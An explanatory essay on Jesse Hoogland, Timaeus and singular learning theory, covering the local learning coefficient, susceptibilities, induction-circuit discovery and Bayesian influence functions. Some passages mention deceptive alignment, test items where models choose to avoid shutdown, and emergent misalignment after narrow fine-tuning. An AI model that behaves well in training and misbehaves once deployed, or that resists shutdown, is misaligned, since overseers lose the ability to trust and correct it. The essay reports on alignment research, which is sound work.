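# Jesse Hoogland and Timaeus on susceptibilities, data attribution and shaping models through training data

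## Why Hoogland treats alignment as a question of choosing training data

Jesse Hoogland is a co-founder and the executive director of Timaeus, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making sure an AI system tries to do what a human wants. Timaeus approaches the problem through singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Hoogland studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam and told Hsu, host of the podcast *Manifold*, about working at a health-technology startup for a year before moving into AI safety. Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and early in 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year.

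In 2025 Hoogland argued that alignment is a matter of choosing the right training data, and that nobody yet understands how data affects a network well enough to choose it reliably. The fullest statement of this argument is *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), with Hoogland as one of three joint first authors. Hoogland's own post *SLT for AI Safety* followed in July. The research organisation FAR.AI published Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), dated 16 September.

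1. The methods that developers use to align models are ordinary deep learning methods with different data.
2. Training data determines the structures inside a model, and those structures determine how it behaves in deployment.
3. Two models with the same training loss (prediction error) may have learned different algorithms, and two models that behave alike in training may behave differently afterwards.
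4. So alignment needs a science of how data shapes structure.

### The same methods with different data

Hoogland supports the opening premise with pairs of techniques that share a training method. Training a model to predict the next piece of text is called pretraining when the text comes from the internet, and safety fine-tuning when the text demonstrates good conduct. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, produces reasoning models when an automatic checker marks answers to maths and coding problems. When the reward is learned from people's preferences, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method. A model can also rewrite its own training data, either to get better at maths or to conform to a written set of moral principles.

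Within each pair, the data changes but the method stays the same. The method does differ between pairs, since predicting text and maximising a reward are different objectives, so the premise is general only if rewards and preference judgements also count as "data". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues count them this way when they write of the "effective data distribution". This broad definition makes the premise nearly true by definition, but it still makes the substantive claim that developers have no separate tool for setting a model's values. Hoogland also told Hsu that a model's motivations come out of the same training process as its abilities, and that nobody controls them directly.

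A listener at the talk asked why data should matter more than the other ingredients, which Hoogland had listed as compute and memory. Hoogland answered that a single architecture trained on different data sets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar internal representations. The architecture has to be expressive enough and the optimiser has to start from a sensible place, but Hoogland thinks these matter less than the data in determining which algorithms a model learns. This is a fair answer about architecture, but it doesn't address compute. The similarity between architectures is also disputed, and the position paper cites Chughtai and colleagues (2023) for a contrary view.

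The strongest outside evidence of how far data alone can change a model's behavior comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality material, varying only the content about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, was one that would be tempting for a system with almost any goal. The model trained on unaltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

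Those figures come from questions whose scenarios the team had also used to generate the documents, so familiarity could explain some of the drop. But on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. The difference also remained after identical post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the original questions were then 34% and 9%.

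Other results in the study fit the slogan "you are what you eat" poorly. Training on documents about misbehaving AIs raised the misalignment rate only from 45% to 51% and made no difference on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on those documents was less misaligned than the baseline. O'Brien, a co-author, reports that the good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples (here, risky advice).

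In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic reported similarly uneven effects in its Claude models. Training on data that resembled a misalignment test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, whereas documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs improved alignment more widely. Demonstrations of the desired behaviour alone were often not enough, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better. These results support two claims that Hoogland's argument relies on. Training data can change a model a great deal, and it is hard to predict from what the data looks like how far the effect will reach.

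### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base the link between data and internal structure on studies of small transformers, the architecture behind language models. These networks first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer runs of words, and later induction patterns, in which the model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. They learn common, simple regularities in the data before more elaborate ones. There is less evidence for the link from structure to behaviour in deployment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present it as a position, and concede that there is still no mathematical account of how learned algorithms relate to generalisation.

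In the talk, Hoogland distinguishes two ways things can go wrong. One concerns learning. Two networks can reach the same loss on the same data using different algorithms, so a developer cannot determine from the loss which algorithm a network has learned. The other concerns generalisation. Hoogland's example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves just as an aligned one would throughout training and then misbehaves once deployed. Testing on the training distribution cannot distinguish the two models because they behave identically on it.

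This fits poorly with the answer Hoogland gave the listener. If networks can fit the same data equally well with different algorithms, the data alone doesn't determine the algorithm, and the starting weights or the optimiser must also affect it. Hoogland resolves this by adding the learning process to the chain. Data and architecture determine a loss landscape, the optimiser moves across it, and the point where it stops determines which algorithm the developer gets. This explanation needs a theory of where the optimiser stops.

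### Loss, degeneracy and free energy

A neural network's loss landscape is its loss as a function of all its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. These landscapes are degenerate, meaning that the weights can change in some directions without raising the loss. In the textbook picture, by contrast, the best solution is the bottom of a bowl, and any step away from it raises the loss.

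Hoogland illustrates this with a dead neuron. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is below a threshold. If its input is below the threshold on every example, the neuron always outputs zero. The weights that carry its output onwards then only multiply zero, so they can take any value without changing the function the network computes. Each of those weights is a flat direction in the landscape, so the landscape's geometry reflects the fact that the algorithm doesn't use the neuron.

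SLT measures degeneracy with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. For a single weight w with loss w², these weights span an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For loss w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the two widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The w⁴ loss is flatter around its minimum, and its lower λ means that the solution is simpler, in that it takes less precision to specify. Hoogland compares the LLC to the length of a program.

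Which solution does a learner end up with? In Bayesian learning one begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weights, and updates it on n training examples. The result is the posterior, in which a setting of the weights has probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × loss). A whole region of weights can therefore be probable for two reasons: its best point has a low loss, or it contains a great many points that are nearly as good. Watanabe's free energy formula puts the two on one scale. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior probability, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable, and for large n

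free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n,

with the loss taken at the region's best point and smaller terms left out.

The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution with a slightly worse loss can have the lower free energy when there is little data, but the more accurate solution always does once there is enough. The switch happens where n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. For example, if the accurate solution's loss were 0.001 lower and its LLC 20 higher (invented numbers), n / log n would have to reach 20,000, which happens at about 248,000 examples. Below that threshold, the posterior is mostly concentrated on the simpler solution, and near it the posterior shifts quickly to the more accurate one as n grows.

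Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this could be a problem for alignment. In their argument, the crude solution is a shortcut that satisfies the specification on most training inputs, and the accurate one is the behaviour the developers intended, with all its exceptions and fine moral distinctions. Even if the data specifies the intended behaviour perfectly, so that nothing else reaches the lowest loss, a learner with finite data may settle on the shortcut. This is a proof of concept. Nobody has measured the LLC of "aligned" and "misaligned" solutions in a large model and found that it is lower for the misaligned ones.

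The LLC also bears on the older puzzle of why networks with billions of parameters don't just memorise their data. In the classical formula, the expected error on new data rises with the number of parameters. SLT replaces the number of parameters with the LLC, and for a Bayesian learner the extra error is about λ / n. Hoogland says SLT "solves" generalisation in this setting. He uses the quotation marks because the result holds for large n, and only for new data from the same distribution as the training data.

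### The local posterior and how to sample from it

Nobody can compute the full posterior of a large network, so Timaeus works with the local posterior, a distribution over the weights near one trained model that favours those with low loss. Researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They start at the trained weights and take gradient descent steps, adding to each step a little random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The noise keeps the weights moving, the gradient keeps them away from high loss, and the weights visited approximate samples from the local posterior. If their average loss is barely above the loss at the start, the surrounding loss landscape is flat and the LLC is low. SGLD is similar enough to training that Timaeus has a rule of thumb that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. A few hundred samples often gave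 consistent measurements, even in models with billions of parameters.

### Two hypotheses

Hoogland's programme rests on two conjectures about this geometry. The first, structural Bayesianism, is that the geometry of the loss landscape around a trained network reflects the algorithm the network has learned. If so, researchers could infer the algorithm from the landscape, which Hoogland suspects may be more tractable than reading it directly from the weights or activations. The dead neuron is a clear example. But the LLC is a single number that very different algorithms can share, so inferring the algorithm requires finer measurements. Timaeus is trying to supply these with susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, which both track how averages over the local posterior respond to small changes in the data.

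The other conjecture is the S4 correspondence, named for four kinds of structure. It holds that patterns in the data shape the geometry of the landscape, which shapes how the model develops during training, which in turn determines the algorithms in the final model. In support, Timaeus points to small language models that train in distinct stages. Changes in the LLC mark stage boundaries that don't show in the loss curve, and particular stages match particular patterns in text. Interpretability would mean inferring the algorithm from the geometry. Alignment would mean working backwards from a desired algorithm to data that would produce it, which Hoogland calls patterning.

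### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

SLT's theorems are about the Bayesian posterior, but developers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian updating. SGD follows one path downhill from one starting point. It may never reach the region with the lowest free energy, or it may stay in a region long after the posterior would have left it.

Hoogland accepts that Bayesian learning differs from the way networks are usually trained. He treats it as an idealised model of training, from which researchers can derive predictions and check them on networks trained in the usual way. The position paper's best example is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorising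 solution with a higher one. The Bayesian posterior would also shift from the general solution to the memorising one as n grows.

Such a match is limited evidence because it is only a match of order, and many accounts of learning have simple things coming before complicated ones. The agreement between rising LLC and falling loss is more specific, but it gives no rule for converting training steps into a value of n, which the formula needs to predict when SGD will leave a shortcut. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different objection. Real networks are finite and have very many dimensions, which limits how far SLT applies even to Bayesian learning in them. On this view, the experiments are valuable as thermodynamic interpretations of machine learning but don't confirm SLT proper. This objection would not undermine the measuring tools, but it would weaken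 the claim that theorems support them.

### When the model makes its own data

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the thesis that alignment is a question of choosing training data. The model's own actions generate the episodes it learns from, so the developer never supplies a fixed data set. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this "a further challenge", and Hoogland skipped it in the talk for lack of time. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. The paper is by colleagues at Timaeus, and Hoogland is not an author.

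They replace the loss with regret, which is how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable. Each data point is an episode together with the policy that produced it. To judge a candidate policy from another policy's episodes, they weight each episode by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The free energy is again n × regret + λ × log n. The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting state. This holds in an environment without chance if the model can represent an optimal policy, but it fails if luck can raise an episode's reward above that expected value.

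Their experiment put a simulated mouse in a small grid with a piece of cheese. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse's behaviour changed in two jumps. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight for the cheese. Over 25 runs, the estimated LLC averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these stages, and regret fell as the LLC rose. The team had picked these settings because they most often produced both jumps. Stopping training at the second stage would have produced an agent that headed for the corner rather than the cheese. According to the theory, this would not necessarily be a failure of optimisation, because a simpler policy can be favoured over a better one while data is limited.

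Here a developer can choose the starting situations, among other things. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner learns to seek the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is elsewhere, but the corner-seeking stages do not arise when the cheese is always placed at random. So Hoogland's thesis still applies if "choosing data" includes choosing environments and rewards. But Elliott and colleagues also found that raising the discount rate, which sets how much a delayed reward still counts, from 0.98 to 0.99 removed the corner-seeking middle stage. The discount rate is part of the objective, and people would not ordinarily call it data. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that how the idealised learner relates to SGD remains an open problem here too.

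### Whether alignment needs the theory

A sceptic can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion, because developers might continue to try data sets and keep the ones that work, as they have done with considerable success. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, did not draw on SLT.

Hoogland uses the steam engine to answer the objection that safety doesn't require deep understanding. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. An understanding of heat came decades later, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that it became necessary for safety as engineers pushed to higher pressures and temperatures. The history supports the sceptic more than they allow, because the committee's remedies were empirical. It also supports the narrower claim that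 experience with tested conditions gives little assurance about untested ones, where they expect advanced AI to operate. They also address the opposite objection, that the required understanding is out of reach. They reply that researchers have already found rich structure in large language models using sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out interpretable features inside a network, and that larger models could prove easier to interpret. They add that science has overcome seemingly impenetrable barriers before, but admit that the degree of understanding safety requires may still be unattainable.

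Hoogland's public position has since shifted. In the talk, Hoogland said alignment was about "choosing the right data. That's it." In 2026 Hoogland and other members of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a larger non-profit first called Sequent. In a launch post that Hoogland co-wrote, the founders write that Timaeus's work "cannot itself provide the full picture". In their view, developers might learn from it when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. For the latter, the founders look to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

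This is a narrower position, though a joint post is weaker evidence of Hoogland's own views than a talk. The position paper had set aside the question of whose purposes an AI should serve. The launch post goes further and makes the theory of data depend on another field for its target. The new organisation treats SLT as one of several approaches, alongside work on game theory and on what models know, and its founders write that all of them could fail. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million given outright and $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs, to be spent on higher-confidence alignment or on finding out why it is hard.

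## How susceptibilities link parts of a network to patterns in the data

Susceptibilities give a finer picture of the loss landscape than the LLC. The word comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how fast its magnetisation changes as an outside field grows. For a neural network, the data distribution takes the place of the field. Researchers pick an observable, any quantity they can compute from the weights, and measure how fast its average over the local posterior changes as the data distribution shifts slightly.

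*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and tried it on a small language model. Hoogland is one of the paper's four authors, all at Timaeus. Colleagues wrote the later papers on susceptibilities discussed below, and Hoogland is not an author on them.

### From a derivative to a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ some other distribution, such as legal text. Mixing in a fraction h of the new data gives q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′. The loss at fixed weights w is an average over data, so on the mixture it equals L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The posterior's factor exp(−n × loss) now becomes exp(−nβ × loss), where β is an inverse temperature that the researcher chooses. A larger nβ concentrates the posterior more tightly on low-loss weights. Writing ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of an observable φ under the posterior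 for the mixed data, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, taken at h = 0.

To compute it, note that the new data multiply the unnormalised probability of each setting by exp(−nβhΔL), which for small h is about 1 − nβhΔL. The sum that gives the average of φ becomes ⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩, and the total probability, by which one has to divide, becomes 1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing and keeping only terms of first order in h leaves

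⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Every average on the right-hand side uses the original posterior, so a researcher can sample weights around the trained model once, compute losses on the new data at each sample, and estimate the response without retraining. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, picture the samples as a cloud of points. The new data shift probability from points with above-average ΔL to the others, which changes the average of φ only if φ and ΔL are correlated.

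In an invented example, the weights have two equally probable settings. φ is 1 and ΔL is 0 at the first setting, while φ is 3 and ΔL is 1 at the second. The average of φ is therefore 2, and the covariance of φ and ΔL is 0.5. With nβ = 30 and 1% new data, the formula predicts that the average of φ will fall by 30 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.15, to 1.85. Reweighting the two settings exactly gives 1.851.

The identity was known long before it was used on neural networks. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) trace it through statistical mechanics and Bayesian statistics, and prove that estimates from a finite data set converge to the true susceptibility even when the loss landscape is degenerate. Their proof does not cover the error that SGLD adds by sampling the posterior only approximately. The identity describes the posterior, so it does not by itself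 show what gradient descent would do if someone retrained the network on the mixed data.

### A magnet with walls in it

In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer published in May, Elliott and Murfet (2026) use the Ising model to explain why such covariances should reveal internal structure. The Ising model, physicists' standard toy model of a magnet, is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), in which neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. They took a 20 × 20 grid and disabled some of the sites to make walls. Region A filled the left half. On the right, a horizontal wall separated region B at the top from region C at the bottom, and both were open to A.

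They placed two probe spins in each region, drew 20,000 samples of the whole grid, and computed the covariance of each probe with each region's magnetisation, the sum of its spins.

| Probe | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (upper part of A) | 25–41 | about 15 | about 3 |
| A2 (lower part of A) | 25–41 | about 4 | about 13 |
| Both probes in B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Both probes in C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

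A reader who had never seen the grid could work out most of its layout from these numbers. Each probe varies most with its own region. B and C hardly affect each other, so something blocks the way between them, while A borders both. The difference between the two probes in A also matches their positions, since A1 lies nearer to B and A2 nearer to C. However, the experimenters had to define the three regions beforehand, much as researchers studying a transformer take its attention heads as given.

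The result also depends on temperature. In a simpler experiment, Elliott and Murfet split the grid in two with a wall that had a single gap. At intermediate temperatures, a probe's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the critical temperature, where correlations stretch across the whole grid, the ratio dropped towards 1, so the covariances barely revealed the wall. In a network, nβ acts as the inverse temperature, so choosing it poorly could hide real structure. Baker and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands well how the sampling settings affect susceptibilities.

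### An attention head as the observable

In a transformer, an attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. To build an observable for one head, Baker and colleagues vary only that head's weights and hold all the others at their trained values. The observable φ is the resulting overall loss minus the trained model's loss. Its average is proportional to an LLC for that head alone, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the head's complexity changes as the data shift.

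The smallest possible shift in the data gives extra weight to a single token y after a context x. If ℓ is the model's loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

The susceptibility to a whole data set is the average of these values over its tokens. Baker and colleagues checked this by measuring both quantities directly and found a correlation of 0.958.

If changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on y, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. The natural explanation is that the head helps to predict y, which they call "expression". If changes that damage the model overall make y more likely, the susceptibility is positive. The head was then presumably making y less likely, which they call "suppression".

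The formula subtracts the average loss L, so the susceptibility is positive whenever damage to the head raises the loss on y by less than it raises the average loss. A token unrelated to the head therefore also gets a positive value. Because the sign is relative to other tokens, a positive value doesn't prove that the head suppresses y.

A head's susceptibility for a token also depends on the context. In text from scientific papers, one first-layer head had positive susceptibilities for "to" in ordinary sentences and negative ones for "to" inside mathematical typesetting commands.

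### Finding the induction circuit

The test model was a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads, without the feed-forward layers found in ordinary language models. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, including code, court opinions, patents and emails. For each layer, they built a matrix with a row for every token and a column for every head, and standardised the columns. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for the few patterns that account for most of the variation in each matrix. They call this approach structural inference.

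| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Pattern in the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, loosely |

All heads behave alike on PC1. Their susceptibilities are mostly positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to split the stream of tokens into words, one of the first problems in learning a language.

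Part of this uniformity could come from the estimator. Calculating a covariance requires the average of ℓ − L, and Baker and colleagues take that average over samples in which all the weights vary, not only the head's. Each head's column therefore includes the same per-token quantity, multiplied by a constant for that head, and standardising removes much of the difference in scale. The columns would resemble one another to some degree even if the heads had unrelated functions.

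PC2 separates the five heads of the induction circuit, which have positive loadings, from the other eleven heads, which have negative ones. The circuit is responsible for the model's induction patterns. In "the cat … the", for example, a previous-token head marks "cat" as the token that followed the first "the", and an induction head uses that mark to predict "cat" after the second. In this model the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7 (the layer, counted from zero, then the head). They work with the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and with 0:5, which attends to the current token.

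Each principal component's contribution to an entry of the matrix is the token's score multiplied by the head's loading. Repeated sequences, such as the second "cat", have negative scores on PC2. Head 1:6 has a positive loading, so its contribution for that token is negative, which means expression. Head 1:3, which is outside the circuit, has a negative loading, so its contribution is positive, which means suppression. Word endings have positive scores, so for them the contribution is suppression for head 1:6 and expression for head 1:3. Only the products are meaningful, because reversing the signs of all scores and loadings together would leave every product unchanged.

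This arithmetic covers only PC2. PC1 is far larger and pushes repeated sequences towards positive values in every head. In an invented example, if PC1 contributed +1.0 to both heads and PC2 contributed −0.3 to head 1:6 and +0.3 to head 1:3, the totals would be +0.7 and +1.3. In the measurements on patent text, the susceptibilities of head 1:6 likewise moved upwards on repeated sequences, but less than those of heads 1:0 to 1:5. PC2 therefore supports only a relative claim, that the induction heads favour repeated sequences more than their neighbours do.

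PC3 is harder to interpret. Earlier work had found that three of its five positively loaded heads help to close brackets, but the role of another, 1:4, is unclear. Baker and colleagues consider the match weaker than the one for PC2.

The PC2 result was a test with a known answer, since Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had already identified this circuit in the same model in 2024, but PCA did not use that answer. Baker and colleagues also repeated the analysis on three more models trained from different random starting points. The circuit sits in different heads in each model, with induction head 1:0 in one and 1:1 and 1:3 in another, and PC2 picked out the right heads in all four.

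PC2 explains only 0.39% of the variance, but once PC1 is set aside as common to all heads, PC2 accounts for about 39% of what remains in the first layer and 45% in the second. It was also stable when Baker and colleagues drew new samples of tokens. However, they recognised it as the induction circuit because they had the earlier labels. In a model that nobody had studied, such a small component would be easy to miss.

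### Comparison with ablation, and the cost

The usual way to find out what a head does is ablation, which means setting its output to zero and measuring how the loss on each token changes. If a negative susceptibility means that a head helps to predict a token, removing the head should raise the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues compared the two measures for two heads on code and mathematics problems, and found almost no correlation. They count this in favour of susceptibilities because it shows that susceptibilities do not duplicate ablation.

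It also leaves the talk of expression and suppression unsupported at the level of single tokens. Ablation is an imperfect test, because deleting a head puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and later layers may compensate. But a second check also failed. Baker and colleagues tested whether a head with negative susceptibility for a token directly raises that token's score through its output weights, and they rejected the idea after finding tiny slopes of inconsistent sign. The grouping of heads in PC2 is better evidence, because it agrees with what earlier studies found by other methods.

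Cost is the other obstacle. Each head needs its own sampling run, since only that head's weights may move. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of analysing one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training) as

(number of components) × (about 100 samples) × (one training step + one forward pass per probe data set).

Computing susceptibilities for all 384 heads cost about $2,000 for a 410-million-parameter model and $5,000 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, both from Pythia, a family of open language models that researchers often study. They say that ablation studies scale similarly apart from the sampling, and that a subset of the heads may be enough. The cost is modest for a single checkpoint, but following a model through training multiplies it. Baker and colleagues are less sure that the analysis will scale, and do not expect PCA alone to uncover interesting structure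 in larger models.

### Structure over training, and structure nobody had labelled

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same small transformer through training. They gave each token a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the vectors with UMAP, a technique for flattening high-dimensional data that is designed to keep neighbouring points close. The points form a long, thin body whose length corresponds to PC1. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 the body thickens, and repeated sequences collect along one side. According to earlier measurements, the induction circuit forms in roughly the same period. PC2's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%.

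The picture also contained an unexpected group of spaces and line breaks, which split off from the body and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin". The further out a token lies on the fin, the more spaces come before it, up to several hundred. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps with many heads at once. This partly answers the complaint that the method only rediscovers known circuits. The researchers have not yet identified a mechanism for the counting, and the model's tokeniser, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens, probably makes the fin more prominent.

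Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. They computed susceptibility vectors for 780,000 tokens in the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. They found 510 clusters. A language model labelled the clusters and people checked the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

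The clusters often group tokens by function instead of identity. Asterisks for multiplication and for italics fall into different clusters, as do opening brackets in function calls and in multiple-choice lists. The variable names h, u and y share a cluster when they follow a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues explain this by breaking the data distribution into "modes", statistical patterns that make certain tokens follow certain contexts. A token's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore get similar vectors, provided the network responds to the pattern they share.

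As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which work from a network's activations rather than its loss landscape. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The researchers warn against reading much into this rate because the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and because several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster. The overlap suggests that both methods pick up some of the same regularities. The unmatched clusters could be structure that the autoencoders missed, or noise.

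These clusters are groups of tokens, and listing them reveals little about what each head does. Tokens from the Pythia-14M clusters stayed close together in susceptibility space in every model tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters, as one would expect if the clusters mainly reflect patterns in the text that all the models learn. Clustering tokens directly in the larger models produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so Gordon and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from noisier sampling and distances in high dimensions, or from the models responding to so many modes that the clusters blur.

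### Results from larger models

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied susceptibilities to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers according to human preferences. They used the results to re-weight the model's training data. To avoid sampling each attention head separately, they used losses on 3 or 15 parts of a benchmark as the observables. These losses depend on all the weights together, so the same samples can serve for every observable. However, the resulting matrix links training examples to behaviour and no longer shows which parts of the network are responsible.

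The closest outside test of the link between susceptibilities and a network's parts is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They tested the assumption underlying susceptibilities, that the loss landscape around a component reflects the component's role, but did not measure susceptibilities themselves. They first used interventions to find a 26-component circuit in Pythia-1B that completes nested brackets. They then measured the landscape around all 144 of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 points in training.

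At the end of training, the components' rankings by estimated LLC and by ablation effect agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. During training, changes in a component's average curvature tracked changes in its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. But pairing each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so most of that agreement was a trend common to all components, much as PC1 is common to all heads in the small transformer. A measure that counts the tightly constrained directions around a component was more specific to the component, but it barely tracked the growth of the circuit's components. When Ji and colleagues replaced their synthetic bracket strings with brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation of 0.64 fell to 0.16.

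## How Bayesian influence functions trace behaviour to training examples

Susceptibilities mostly link parts of a network to patterns in text. Someone choosing training data also needs to know which individual examples make a model behave as it does. Finding those examples is called training data attribution. The direct approach is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for millions of examples is infeasible. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining.

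Kreer, Wu and colleagues developed a new estimate, the Bayesian influence function (BIF), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2026). Hoogland conceived the project, derived the local form of the BIF and led the writing, while Philipp Kreer led the experiments. The team released the paper in September 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

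### The classical formula

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Suppose training has reached weights w* that minimise the total loss, the sum of the losses ℓₖ on all the training examples. The gradient of the total loss, the vector of its slopes with respect to the weights, is zero at w*. Multiplying example i's loss by 1 + h, for a small h, adds h∇ℓᵢ to this gradient, so the minimum moves.

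The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, determines how far. Moving the weights by δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, so the new minimum is where Hδ + h∇ℓᵢ = 0. Solving for δ gives −hH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. An observable φ changes by ∇φ · δ, and dividing by h gives the classical influence function:

IF(i, φ) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

φ is usually the loss on a query, such as an answer whose origin a researcher wants to find. If the influence is negative, giving the training example more weight lowers the query's loss, so the example helps.

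This formula has two problems for neural networks. The gradient stays the same along a flat direction of the loss landscape, so H has no inverse and the equation for δ has no unique solution. The Hessian is also enormous, with about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with 2.8 billion weights.

Researchers usually handle flat directions by damping, which adds a constant γ to each diagonal entry of H so that H can be inverted. The leading approximation for dealing with the Hessian's size is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately and replaces its block of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices. Fitting these matrices takes time that grows with the cube of the layer's width. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers, and its simplified structure introduces an error that more data can't remove.

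### A covariance instead of an inverse

The BIF measures how the average of φ over the local posterior changes when example i gets more weight. By the covariance identity behind susceptibilities, the influence of example i on the loss of query j is

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where the weights w have probability proportional to exp(−Σℓₖ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The term with γ keeps them near the trained model. If changes to the weights that raise the loss on i also tend to raise the loss on j, the covariance is positive and the BIF is negative, so training more on i should help with j. The formula needs no Hessian, and flat directions do it no harm.

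Statisticians already knew the covariance form as the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife. Kreer and colleagues contributed the local version, which applies to a single trained network, and a way to estimate it at scale.

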